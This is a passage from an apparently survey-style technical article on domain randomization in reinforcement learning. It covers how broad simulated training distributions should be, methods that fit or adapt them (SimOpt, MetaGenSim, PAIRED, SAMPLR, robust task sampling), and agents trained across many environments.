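Most robot simulators draw parameters from continuous ranges, so there are infinitely many possible environments. Chen and colleagues extend their bound to this case by replacing $M$ with $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the probability that a random draw lands near the real system. Hu, Zhong and colleagues object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) that the extended bound is useful only if $\nu$ stays above some constant, which is rarely true in continuous domains.

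The problem gets worse with every added parameter. Suppose a draw counts as near if each parameter is within 10% of its range's width on either side of the true value. Then $\nu$ is 20% with one parameter, 0.03% with five, and about one in ten million with ten. With ten parameters, the main term of the bound is therefore ten million times larger than if every draw were near. Halving all ten ranges would make near draws about a thousand times more common, provided the real system stayed well inside the narrower ranges.

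This is still only an upper bound, and its proof does not establish any benefit from training on systems far from the real one. But in practice, a robot that has learned to walk with a heavy load has also learned much of what it needs to walk with a light one. Hu and colleagues' objection weakens the theoretical guarantee but does not show that domain randomization fails in high dimensions.

Hu and colleagues analyse training that minimizes the largest gap over all simulated systems instead of maximizing the average reward. If some policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every system, the policy chosen this way does too, so the bound no longer depends on $\nu$. For linear systems with noisy observations, they prove a gap of order $\sqrt{\delta H}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ measures the complexity of the set of systems. The real system must still belong to the set. Training for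 the worst case can also lower average performance, and Biedenkapp describes the resulting policies as highly conservative.

### How much randomness the data justify

Designers can often run experiments on the real robot before they choose a range. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) compares three ways to use such data to choose a controller for a linear system, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, where $w_t$ is noise and the cost is quadratic in the state and control. Data from $N$ experiments give an estimate of $A$ and $B$ and an ellipsoid that contains the true values with high probability.

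- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Robust control minimizes the worst excess cost over the ellipsoid.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn from a distribution around the estimate.

Let $S$ measure how sensitive the cost is to errors in each parameter, $F$ how much information each experiment gives about the parameters, and $d$ the number of parameters. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the bounds on excess cost are

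$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(SF^{-1})}{N}\ \text{ for certainty equivalence and domain randomization,}\qquad \frac{d\,\lVert SF^{-1}\rVert}{N}\ \text{ for robust control.}$$

Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on the rate on the left. Its numerator is the sum of the parameters' contributions, while the numerator of the robust-control bound is the largest contribution multiplied by the number of parameters. If one parameter contributes 1 and nine others contribute 0.01 each, the sum is 1.09 and the robust-control numerator is 10. Fujinami and colleagues believe robust control does converge more slowly, but they have not proved it.

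Domain randomization achieves the optimal rate only if its distribution narrows as data accumulate. Its bound contains a term $2\,\mathrm{tr}(VS)$, where $V$ is the covariance of the sampling distribution. If the designer keeps the original ranges, this term does not shrink as the robot performs more experiments. Fujinami and colleagues therefore sample uniformly from the ellipsoid, whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of experiments. $V$ is then proportional to $1/N$, like the rest of the bound. Randomization still makes the leading term at least five times larger than in the same bound with $V=0$, so its cost may be above the optimum even though it achieves the optimal rate.

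Randomization is useful because certainty equivalence can fail badly with little data. In one of their examples, the state grows by 5% per step, but the estimate is 1%. The objective penalizes control heavily, so the controller based on the estimate subtracts only 4.24% of the state per step, and the real system still grows without limit. If domain randomization instead sampled growth rates from −5% to 7%, the controller would have to subtract more than 7%, because even a rare unstable system has infinite cost and makes the average infinite. That would also stabilize the real system. In the braking example, however, the penalty for a failure was only 100 points, so a policy could still average well despite a few crashes.

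In simulations of a three-dimensional system, domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilize the system, and domain randomization later converged faster than robust control. Fujinami and colleagues could prove this low-data advantage only for robust control. They also assume that some choice of $A$ and $B$ describes the real system exactly. This is rarely true of robots, and domain randomization's ability to cope with errors in the model itself may be a major reason it works in practice.

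*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) found that sampling new systems at every training step gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set.

Lee gives similar advice for robots in general, warning that "Broader is not always better." Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain.

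### Three ranges for a walking humanoid

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three widths of randomization for a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg. The policy's recurrent network summarized recent observations, so the policy could in principle adapt to its environment. The table gives the main ranges and the error in forward speed.

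| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and body masses, relative to default | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0–1.5 | 0–2.9 | 0–4.0 |
| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay (ms) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Forward speed error (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The intermediate range performed best and the narrow one worst. Errors in sideways speed and turning were similar for all three. Cha and colleagues do not state the test conditions next to these results, but the reference figure matches one from another test in the paper to four decimal places. In that test, the robot had to walk forward at 0.8 m/s with default parameters in the MuJoCo simulator, so the comparison was probably run in simulation, not on the real robot.

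If so, the narrow range's poor result does not mean that a mismatched prior outperformed a matched one. The policies were trained in Isaac Gym, whose physics differs from MuJoCo's even with the same parameters, and a policy trained on little variation may have performed poorly when the simulator changed. The wide range covered more variation than the reference range but still gave worse results, which is consistent with Cha and colleagues' explanation that very wide ranges make a policy too cautious.

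The reference range also had an advantage, because Cha and colleagues had adjusted it to balance robustness and accuracy on this robot. The measurements may not be very consistent either. In a different test with default parameters and the same target of 0.8 m/s, the reference policy averaged only 0.42 m/s. That implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s, larger than any in the table, so either the two tests differed in some way or the results vary a great deal.

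Other tests in the paper changed conditions that none of the ranges covered. When Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints in simulation, the policy trained on the reference range stopped moving forward. On soft, rough ground with modified feet, it fell within six seconds in all three training runs. The real robot walked well on the laboratory floor but fell in every run on a 6 cm thick gym mat.

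Cha and colleagues had more success when they broadened training in a different way. In each episode, a small neural network with random weights turned the robot's state into extra joint torques of up to 50 N·m. These torques could imitate springs, sticky gears and other effects that the simulator's parameters cannot represent. The resulting policy crossed the mat in every run. In the default MuJoCo test, its errors were smaller than the reference policy's in all directions except turning, so the extra breadth did little harm to in-distribution performance. Only half of the simulated robots received the extra torques, and they say this restriction was necessary for learning a proper gait. Training therefore used a mixture prior with equal shares of ordinary and unusual environments.

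### Other comparisons of training ranges

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* tests training ranges more systematically, though only in simulation. The study trained three standard algorithms on 18 control tasks, both without randomization and with four increasingly wide ranges for mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. It tested each policy in 15 environments near the defaults and 15 further away.

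Near the defaults, policies trained on the narrowest range often did better than those trained without randomization, but widening the range could remove this advantage. In the more distant environments, policies trained on the two widest ranges did not consistently beat those trained on narrower ones, even though the two widest ranges covered all the test conditions. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, policies trained on the narrowest range did well on values outside that range.

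Hu and colleagues' point about high dimensions may explain part of this. All five parameters were near their defaults in every episode with the narrowest training range, but in only 2.7% of episodes with the second-widest range and 0.16% with the widest. The standard versions of these algorithms have no memory of earlier steps, so the wide ranges also forced them to compromise between parameter settings. The results come from the best of several training runs, which hides any tendency of wide ranges to make training less reliable.

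Randomized training sometimes causes little or no loss of performance in ordinary conditions. In simulation, the bicycle robot performed about as well with randomized training as without it, and its average speed was slightly higher. In *GzDRL* (2026), a small drone balanced a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 randomized test episodes, the policy trained with this variation averaged a reward of 643, and one trained on fixed values averaged 440. During training, the randomized policy's reward was 398 and the fixed policy's was 428. Each policy trained in its own environments, so the difference in training reward does not measure how much randomization reduces in-distribution performance.

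*AffordSim* (2026) tested how the range of object positions in simulated training affected a real robot arm's success at putting a banana on a plate. In the real tests, the banana's position varied within a 10 cm window. In training, it was either fixed or varied within a window of 10, 15, 20 or 30 cm. The most successful model, Pi 0.5, completed 10%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 40% of its trials, respectively. Training on a somewhat wider range than the test range seems to have helped, but each setting had only ten trials, so the decline at 30 cm is a difference of one trial.

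The wider windows also came with more demonstrations, from 300 at 10 cm to 2,700 at 30 cm, which kept the density at three per square centimetre. The central 10 cm window therefore always had about 300, so widening the range never reduced practice in the expected positions. With a fixed budget of 300 demonstrations, the 30 cm window would have left only about 33 for the centre, and the result could have been very different.

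Tests of memory usually keep the training range fixed. *VIRAL* (2025) trains a humanoid to walk and handle objects using camera images. Its policies with a history of observations consistently beat one that saw only the current observation, and longer histories helped further. Removing all visual randomization from training cut success by 35%, but the tests took place in simulation with every randomization switched on, so the broadly trained policy was also the one whose training matched the test conditions. Cha and colleagues varied the range but gave all their policies memory. Training four policies, one for each combination of narrow or wide range and memory or no memory, would test the prediction from the braking example that a wide range reduces speed on the normal road much more when the policy has no memory.

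## Methods that choose how broad to train

A designer who sets the training range by hand has to guess how much the real environment may differ from the expected one. An algorithm can replace that guess by fitting the training distribution to data from the target environment, reshaping it as the policy improves, or searching for environments where the policy does badly. It can also prepare for several possible environments and leave the choice among them until deployment. Each approach still relies on some knowledge of the target, and fails when that knowledge is wrong.

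### Fitting the distribution to a real robot

SimOpt, which Chebotar, Handa and colleagues introduced in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), starts from a rough normal distribution over the simulator's parameters. The algorithm trains a policy on this distribution and runs it three times on the real robot. It then runs the same policy in thousands of simulations and measures, for each parameter setting $\theta$, the discrepancy $D(\theta)$ between the simulated and real observations. The next training distribution $p_{i+1}$ gives more probability to settings with a low discrepancy:

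$$\min_{p_{i+1}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_{i+1}}\left[D(\theta)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{i+1}\,\|\,p_i)\le\kappa$$

The limit $\kappa$ keeps the new distribution close to the one the policy trained on. The cycle then repeats. SimOpt needs only partial observations of the real world and computes rewards only in simulation.

Chebotar and colleagues showed that training on too wide a range can fail. In simulation, they trained a robot arm to open a drawer in a cabinet whose sideways position varied. Training worked when that position had a standard deviation of 2 cm, but at 10 cm the policy reached the handle and failed to open the drawer. Their method, SimOpt, starts with a narrow distribution and shifts it in rounds. It succeeded after three rounds when the cabinet was 15 cm from its expected position, and after five when it was 22 cm away. On real robots, one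 policy swung a peg on a rope into a hole in 18 of 20 trials after two rounds, and another opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round.

The objective does not reward breadth, because the average discrepancy is lowest when all the probability sits on the best-fitting setting. Only the limit on each step and an early stop keep the distribution wide. Chebotar and colleagues also found that errors in the joints' compliance and damping could partly cancel, so a simulator could match the recorded motion and still mispredict a different one. A single normal distribution also cannot represent two separate possibilities, such as a robot that may have either of two grippers.

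Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, object that matching observations is only a proxy for the designer's goal of real-world reward, so they optimize that reward directly. An outer search proposes means and variances for the simulator's parameters, an inner loop trains a policy on each proposal, and the policy's reward in the target environment determines the next proposals. The optimized distribution raised reward over the starting distribution by an average of 102% for a hopping robot and 80% for a walking one.

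These experiments used a second simulator as the target, so trials were easy to run. On a real robot, every proposal would require a full training run and a set of trials. The starting distribution had a variance of 1 for every parameter, regardless of its unit, so part of the gain may come from correcting a poor default.

### Learning which simulations are useful

In *Active Generative Simulation*, Ma, Saxena and colleagues (2026) choose training data by its effect on the policy. Their method, MetaGenSim, trains a robot arm to imitate mostly simulated demonstrations. It needs ten real demonstrations of the target task and 800 simulated ones, spread evenly over four tasks and a range of camera angles, table colours and object positions.

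A second network, the rater, gives every training example a score. The algorithm trains a policy for five steps with higher-scoring examples weighted more heavily, then measures the policy's error on real demonstrations that it held back. By differentiating through those five steps, it finds how each score affected the error and adjusts the rater. After training, the average score of each simulated demonstration shows how useful its settings were. The chance of generating a task $m$ is

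$$p(m)\propto\exp(\bar U_m/\tau)$$

where $\bar U_m$ is the task's average score and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls breadth. Within each task, the method samples new settings near the high-scoring ones.

Ma and colleagues tested the resulting policies on four real tasks, with 20 trials each.

| Training data | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 26 |
| Real, plus 1,600 simulated evenly over the whole range | 23 |
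| Real, plus 800 simulated with MetaGenSim's distribution | 58 |
| Real, plus 800 simulated with settings matched by an expert | 57 |

Training on broad simulated data worked no better than training without simulation, and adding more of it did not help. With 8,000 evenly spread demonstrations instead of 1,600, successes went from 2 to 3 out of 20 on one task and from 3 to 1 on another. MetaGenSim's data could also be too broad or too narrow. On a cube-stacking task, the method normally succeeded 14 times out of 20. Quadrupling the temperatures spread the data widely and cut successes to zero, while sampling much closer to the original 800 demonstrations cut them to seven.

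In one test, Ma and colleagues gave the rater two target tasks at once. The learned mixture was 65% cube stacking, 27% placing a mug in a bin, and 8% other tasks. The policy succeeded in 17 and 14 trials out of 20 on the two targets, compared with 3 and 5 for policies trained on target data alone. The target data contained only real demonstrations, so the improvement does not show that including other tasks helped. The formula for $p(m)$ gives every task some probability, even useless ones. In the table, simulating only the correct task with expert settings did as well as the learned distribution.

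Other tasks clearly matter when the simulator cannot produce the target task. One simulated target, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer, was missing from the simulator's list of tasks. MetaGenSim combined three simpler tasks and outperformed the expert's choice.

All the real trials used object positions from the same range as the real demonstrations. The trials therefore showed better performance in the expected environment but did not include an unexpected one. Ma and colleagues note that a narrow set of real demonstrations can produce a narrow training distribution.

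### Following the policy's progress

Without any data from the target, an algorithm can still judge environments by how well the policy does in them. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, start with a deliberately excessive range $p_0(\theta)$, which includes environments where walking is impossible. Between policy updates, they adjust the training distribution $p_\phi$ to maximize

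$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_0}\left[J(\theta)\ln p_\phi(\theta)\right]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi)$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the current policy's return, rescaled to a standard range. The first term moves training towards environments where the policy succeeds, and the second keeps it close to the original range.

If $p_\phi$ can take any shape, the best distribution is $p_\phi(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\,(J(\theta)+\alpha)$ wherever $J+\alpha$ is positive, because both terms are averages of $\ln p_\phi$ over $p_0$, apart from a constant. Suppose half the environments have a rescaled return of 1 and the other half −1. The harder half gets a third of the episodes with $\alpha=3$, a sixth with $\alpha=1.5$, and none with $\alpha=1$. Mozifian and colleagues found that the distribution collapsed without the second term. It also collapsed in some experiments when they measured returns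 only in environments drawn from $p_\phi$, because environments that had become rare were not tried again.

For a one-legged hopping robot, training began with torso sizes from −0.1 to 0.2 and settled on roughly 0.001 to 0.09. The upper end varied by only about 0.003 over seven runs. The learned distribution produced better policies than the fixed range, even when they were tested over the whole original range. When training used the worst 10% of sampled episodes, the learned distribution reached a high reward in about half the training time.

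The method treats hard and impossible environments alike because the current policy fails in both. For example, a car that has not yet learned to brake on ice would train less on ice, just when it needed more practice. A policy can also earn good returns in an unrealistic environment. The hopping robot's learned friction range still ran from −3 to 3, although no real floor has negative friction. The policy also received the true parameters as input, so these experiments do not show how the method would work for a policy that has to infer them.

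### Why regret is a better target than low reward

Searching for environments where the policy does badly has the opposite effect. A simple version trains an adversary to choose environments that minimize the policy's reward. Consider a policy that has partly learned to drive:

| Road | Best possible reward | Policy's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Icy | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| No grip at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

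An adversary that minimizes reward chooses the road without grip, where training is useless because no policy can do better. If it maximizes regret instead, it chooses the icy road, where the policy has the most to learn.

Computing regret requires the best possible reward, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates regret with a second agent. Both agents train in environments that an adversary generates, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's. The adversary gains nothing from an environment where both agents fail. But if both agents have the same weakness, the estimated regret is near zero in environments that expose it, even though the true regret is large. Later methods replace the adversary with a store of randomly generated environments and most often revisit those where the policy seems to have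 the most left to learn.

### When a curriculum distorts hidden facts

Regret can also be high because the policy lacked information, even when it made the best decision available. Suppose a bridge is icy on 5% of days and the car cannot tell before it crosses. Crossing fast earns 10 points on a dry bridge and −50 on an icy one, while crossing slowly always earns 5. Crossing fast is better, averaging 7 points. But its regret is 55 on an icy bridge and zero on a dry one, so a regret-based curriculum trains the car on icy bridges more often. Once ice makes up more than 8.3% of training, crossing slowly earns more, and the car learns to cross every bridge slowly. In deployment, it then averages 2 points less per crossing than it would by crossing fast.

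*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this a curriculum-induced covariate shift. The curriculum has broadened the prior over something the policy cannot observe, and the resulting loss of in-distribution performance would remain even with perfect training. If the ice were observable, an ideal policy would drive fast on dry bridges and slowly on icy ones, however often each appeared in training.

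The proposed correction, SAMPLR, keeps the curriculum but changes the outcomes the policy learns from. When the car decides to cross fast, the simulator draws the bridge's surface again, using the true frequency of ice and what the car has observed so far. If the car has seen no sign of ice, the new surface is icy 5% of the time. The policy trains on this fictitious crossing, so crossing fast earns 7 points on average, as it would in deployment. The curriculum can still choose which situations the car practises, for example by including more approaches that begin with a small skid.

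SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen configuration, as well as the true frequencies of the hidden facts. In experiments with this kind of hidden randomness, it outperformed curricula without the correction. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) concludes that SAMPLR's policies stay optimal under the true frequencies, unlike those from earlier methods of environment design. This guarantee depends on how accurate the designer's frequencies are. If the bridge is icy on 15% of days and the designer enters 5%, the correction removes the extra ice that would have taught the car to slow down.

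### Sampling the hardest tasks

Robust task sampling starts with a fixed range of environments and trains more on the difficult ones. The usual measure of success is the average return over the worst 10% of environments. Running the policy in every environment to find the difficult ones takes a lot of computation, so recent methods train a network to predict each environment's difficulty from earlier results.

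In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw 64 candidate environments for each one they use, and use a network to predict the policy's return in each candidate. Taking the candidates with the lowest predictions would concentrate training on a tiny region. If difficulty rises steadily as friction falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the hardest 1/64 of candidates have a friction between 0.10 and about 0.114. In one of their tests, an earlier method's performance collapsed with only eight candidates for each environment used. Qu and colleagues therefore choose the batch that maximizes predicted difficulty plus a bonus for the distances between its environments. They also draw each prediction at random from the network's predicted distribution, as in posterior sampling, so environments with uncertain returns are sometimes chosen.

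Their policies had the highest returns in the worst 10% of environments. In a simulated lunar lander, those returns were 73% higher than with ordinary random sampling. Average returns were about the same as with random sampling in most tasks, so the extra practice on hard environments did little harm in ordinary ones. The lander's varied parameter ran from 4 to 20 in training, and Qu and colleagues also tested values outside that range, from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. Their policy lost the least performance, particularly at the low end, where the task was hardest.

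Difficulty predictions can also be out of date. The network learns from the policy's latest results, but by the time the new batch is ready, training has changed the policy and perhaps how the environments rank in difficulty. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* that this delay adds an error proportional to the size of the policy update. Their transformer instead uses the latest results to predict difficulty in the next round. In the lunar lander, the average return in the worst 10% of environments was 265.8, compared with 251.8 for the earlier prediction method and 185.5 for random sampling. Training took 8% longer than with random sampling.

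Both methods define difficulty as a low return, which, unlike regret, doesn't distinguish hard environments from unsolvable ones. They therefore suit a range in which every environment is solvable. Too wide a range, like the one Mozifian and colleagues began with, would fill the batches with robots for which the task is impossible.

### Training for several shift sizes

Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train several policies for different sizes of shift instead of settling on one breadth before deployment. Each policy adapts from its history. For each size $\epsilon$, an adversary chooses a task distribution $q$ on which the policy does badly, subject to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$, where $p$ is the original training distribution. By the mixture formula given earlier, a limit of 0.1 lets the adversary move about 10%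 of training to entirely new tasks, and a limit of 0.7 about half.

To generate new tasks, the method first learns a compact numerical code for each training task. The adversary changes the distribution of codes, and a decoder turns each code into a reward function or a set of dynamics. In a navigation problem where every training goal lay inside a circle, allowing the adversary to make larger changes produced more goals outside it. The theory uses regret, but the adversary in the algorithm lowers the policy's return.

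In deployment, a bandit algorithm chooses among the policies. Each pull runs one policy for several episodes of a new task, and Thompson sampling gradually selects the policy with the highest return more often.

A simplified search problem in the paper shows why the breadth of training matters. A policy explores until it finds a hidden goal, and its regret is one divided by the chance that an episode ends at that goal. The best policy explores each goal in proportion to the square root of its training probability. The table gives the average regret calculated from these assumptions for 100 possible goals, ten of which are familiar.

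| Share of unfamiliar goals in training | 1% unfamiliar in use | 50% unfamiliar in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8 | 200.8 |
| 10% | 21.6 | 100.0 |
| 50% | 40.8 | 80.0 |

The narrowest policy is best under the small shift and far worse under the large one. Once the bandit that chooses among all three policies has settled, its regret is 16.8 under the small shift and 80 under the large. The middle policy alone comes fairly close, with 21.6 and 100, so a designer who expects only a short deployment might do better with a single moderate mixture.

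Ajay and colleagues tested the full method on four simulated control problems. It matched or beat three standard adaptive methods on the original training distribution. Its lead grew with the size of the shift, both for tasks that were rare in training and for tasks outside the training distribution's support. Its performance also fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than that of the other methods. A policy trained only for the largest shift did worse when the actual shift was small, and adaptive selection outperformed a fixed middle level.

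Selection took 250 trials of several episodes each. The comparison was fair because the other methods could use the same number of trials to retrain. However, many deployments cannot run that many, especially when trying the wrong policy may cause a crash. The method also assumes that the new distribution stays fixed while the bandit learns, and that the learned codes can describe the new tasks.

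### One policy for many uncertainty sets

In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) adjust the range of parameters the policy must handle within a single episode. Their policy receives an uncertainty set, which gives a centre and a width for each unknown parameter, and becomes more cautious as the set grows. Several networks estimate the parameters from recent history. The mean of their estimates becomes the new centre and the standard deviation becomes the new width, so the set can shrink at every step. During training, the algorithm draws parameters from the set, predicts the policy's return for each, and improves the policy on the fraction with the lowest predicted returns.

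This combination is useful when a policy can measure some parameters but not others. In one task, a robot arm must put a peg into one of two boxes, the nearer of which accepts only small pegs. The policy can learn how strongly the arm responds to commands from a few movements, but it cannot learn the peg's size before choosing a box. It should therefore adapt to the arm's response and allow for the peg being too large for the nearer box.

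Xie and colleagues tested on environments from smaller sets around new parameter values. They measured the lowest and average returns over 50 environments per set.

| Policy | Peg task, lowest | Peg task, average | Running robot, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to the whole training range | 43.2 | 75.1 | 2,272 |
| Robust to the given set, no measurement | 70.6 | 96.9 | 3,806 |
| Measures parameters, maximizes average return | 73.7 | 101.3 | 3,774 |
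| Measures parameters, robust to the rest | 83.4 | 109.5 | 4,146 |

When the set of possible parameter values was small, preparing for the whole range reduced performance, and giving the policy the set as an input recovered much of the loss. Measuring parameters also helped when the uncertainty was large. With the running robot's entire training range as the initial set, the full method scored 4,281, compared with 3,360 for the policy that received the set but did not measure. But in a walking task with a small four-legged robot, most methods did about equally well.

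Xie and colleagues also gave the policies parameter sets that excluded the true values by up to the width of the set. Performance fell for every policy, but more gradually for the two that measured parameters, because their estimates could move outside the initial set.

However, the width estimate works because limited training leaves some differences between the networks' outputs. The networks train with squared error, so a perfectly trained network outputs the average parameter value given the history. For a peg whose size the arm cannot measure, perfectly trained networks would all output the same average, their standard deviation would be zero, and the policy would stop being cautious. Networks that predict a range of values would measure the remaining uncertainty directly. Training also requires the true parameters of every environment, which a simulator can provide but a collection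 of real environments usually cannot.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | Knowledge of the target | Test of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chebotar and colleagues | A few recordings of the policy running there | Two tasks on real robots |
| Vuong and colleagues | The reward each candidate policy earns there | A second simulator |
| Ma and colleagues | Ten demonstrations of the task | Four tasks on a real robot |
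| Mozifian and colleagues | An outer range that includes it | Simulation, within that range |
| SAMPLR | True frequencies of hidden facts | Simulation |
| Qu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues | A range in which every environment is solvable | Simulation, with one test outside the range |
| Ajay and colleagues | Related training tasks, then 250 trials in deployment | Simulation, inside and outside the support |
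| Xie and colleagues | An initial set of plausible parameters | Simulation, including sets that exclude the truth |

The real-robot results come from methods that used data already collected from the same robot and task they were tested on. These results are good evidence that a fitted distribution can outperform a broad one in a known environment. All the evidence on unexpected environments comes from simulation, where the experimenters chose which parameters could change. No experiment compares all four approaches on the same problem.

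The approaches can be combined because they deal with different kinds of uncertainty. A designer could fit the parameters that a few real runs reveal, such as a car's mass and engine response, and keep a broad distribution for those that will change after deployment, such as the road surface. Fitting the road surface too would match the training only to the weather on the day of those runs.

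## Training across different kinds of environments

Designers can broaden training by widening the range of a numeric parameter, such as friction, mass or camera position, or by adding environments with different rules, observations or tools. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, uses five environments: a shopping site, a quiz with a search engine, a household, a grid world and a crafting game. Unlike friction values, these environments can't be placed on a numeric scale, so it is hard to tell which addition widens the prior more.

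If ten domains have equal shares of training, the mixture formula still implies that having to identify the right one adds at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, to an ideal predictor's total loss over a history. Usually it adds nothing, because the first observation shows whether the agent is reading a web page or moving a robot arm. In that case, adding unrelated domains neither helps nor harms an ideal learner in the expected domain. A real network may perform worse because the domains must share its weights and training steps, or better if they have useful structure in common.

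### Measuring breadth across unlike environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment by its executable rules: which actions are available, how the world changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. They propose to measure the distance between two environments $E$ and $E'$ by how differently they respond to the same agent:

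$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi}\,D\left(P^{\pi}_{E},\,P^{\pi}_{E'}\right)$$

Here $P^{\pi}_{E}$ is the distribution of observations, actions and feedback when policy $\pi$ runs in $E$ for a fixed number of steps, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. The distance between two environments is the largest value of $D$ over a set of test policies. If the distance is zero, each test policy produces the same distribution in both environments, even if the environments' code is different.

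This distance identifies duplicates but is a poor measure of breadth. Suppose $D$ is total variation, which cannot exceed 1. Two slot machines that pay out 50% and 60% of the time are 0.1 apart after one pull and more than 0.99 apart after a thousand. Renaming an agent's tools changes the text on the screen, so it immediately puts the new environment at the maximum distance from the old one, as far away as a different game would be.

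Most designers use simpler measures of diversity. According to *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), they remove tasks with similar descriptions or count the tool categories and applications that their tasks cover. Such counts may not reflect what an agent learns. For example, a shop and a hotel-booking site look like two domains, but an agent may need only one routine of filtering and comparing for both. The paper instead studies agents' behaviour and the gradients (the weight changes that training produces). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, while research on measuring diversity is still limited.

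Surface resemblance can also be a bad guide to transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, generalized well even to realistic domains such as SciWorld. The study found that two properties of training environments go with good performance in other domains, the amount of information in each state and the complexity of planning. It measured planning complexity by the average length of 128 attempts, counting every failure as 50 steps, so an environment can score as complex just because the agent is bad at it. Both properties describe individual environments, so they may help a designer decide what to add, but they don't measure the breadth of the whole collection.

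### Hundreds of tasks in one decision model

For *Vintix II*, Polubarov and colleagues trained a decision-pretrained transformer on 209 tasks from ten domains, including driving, controlling robot hands and heating buildings, and held out another 46 tasks. The training labels came from demonstrators, with a separate policy for each task. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches random actions and 100% matches the demonstrator.

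The agent started with an empty history on the training tasks. It nearly matched the demonstrators' performance in its first episode in four domains and improved over several episodes in most of the others. Giving it 2,500 steps of demonstrations raised its training-task scores by an average of 4.1%.

On held-out tasks, with the same number of demonstration steps, it scored above 75% in four domains.

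| Domain | What was new in the held-out tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | 102% |
| ControlGym (control of physical systems) | Systems, mostly with counterparts in training | 100% |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather, after training on hot and cool | 92% |
| CityLearn (energy use in buildings) | Later months of the year | 78% |

The 46 held-out tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and roughly half differ from them only in weather, month, road layout or the value of one industrial setting. The results show that the agent can handle variations within a domain, much like the agents trained on wider physical ranges.

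Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, allows a better comparison of small and large changes. The agent scored 85% without demonstrations on the 45 training tasks with new goal positions. On five entirely new tasks, such as locking a door, it did worse without demonstrations than with them, although its score with demonstrations was 63% higher than that of the earlier Vintix agent. Polubarov and colleagues cite work arguing that adapting to these five tasks without extra information is unrealistic.

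The agent cannot act in a completely new domain. Tasks with the same format of observations and actions share small input and output networks, and the agent has no such networks for an unfamiliar format. One held-out task for two robot hands had an unfamiliar format, so Polubarov and colleagues gave the agent a score of zero on it.

The improvement over the earlier agent may not come from diversity, because the new agent also had 3.2 times as much data and a different training method. The demonstrators are specialists, but the agent learned from them, so a score near 100% on a training task mainly shows good imitation. One could measure how much breadth reduces performance by training the same transformer on a single domain and comparing the two agents there. The reduction might be larger than it would be with more data, since the model has 928 million parameters and only 710 million steps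 of training data. Polubarov and colleagues note that research on language models recommends about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Randomly generated worlds

A designer who cannot collect enough different tasks can generate them. In *OmniRL*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hundreds of thousands of small artificial worlds. Each world is a table that gives the reward and the probability of every next state for each action in each state. The generator randomizes these tables, and several policies act in each world to produce the training histories. The final version of the paper, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, calls the generator AnyMDP.

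Wang, Shao and colleagues see the lack of large task collections with low structural bias as a major obstacle to in-context reinforcement learning. According to the project page for *OmniRL*, a model trained on too few tasks learns only to recognize those tasks, as Raventós and colleagues' transformers did when task diversity was below a threshold.

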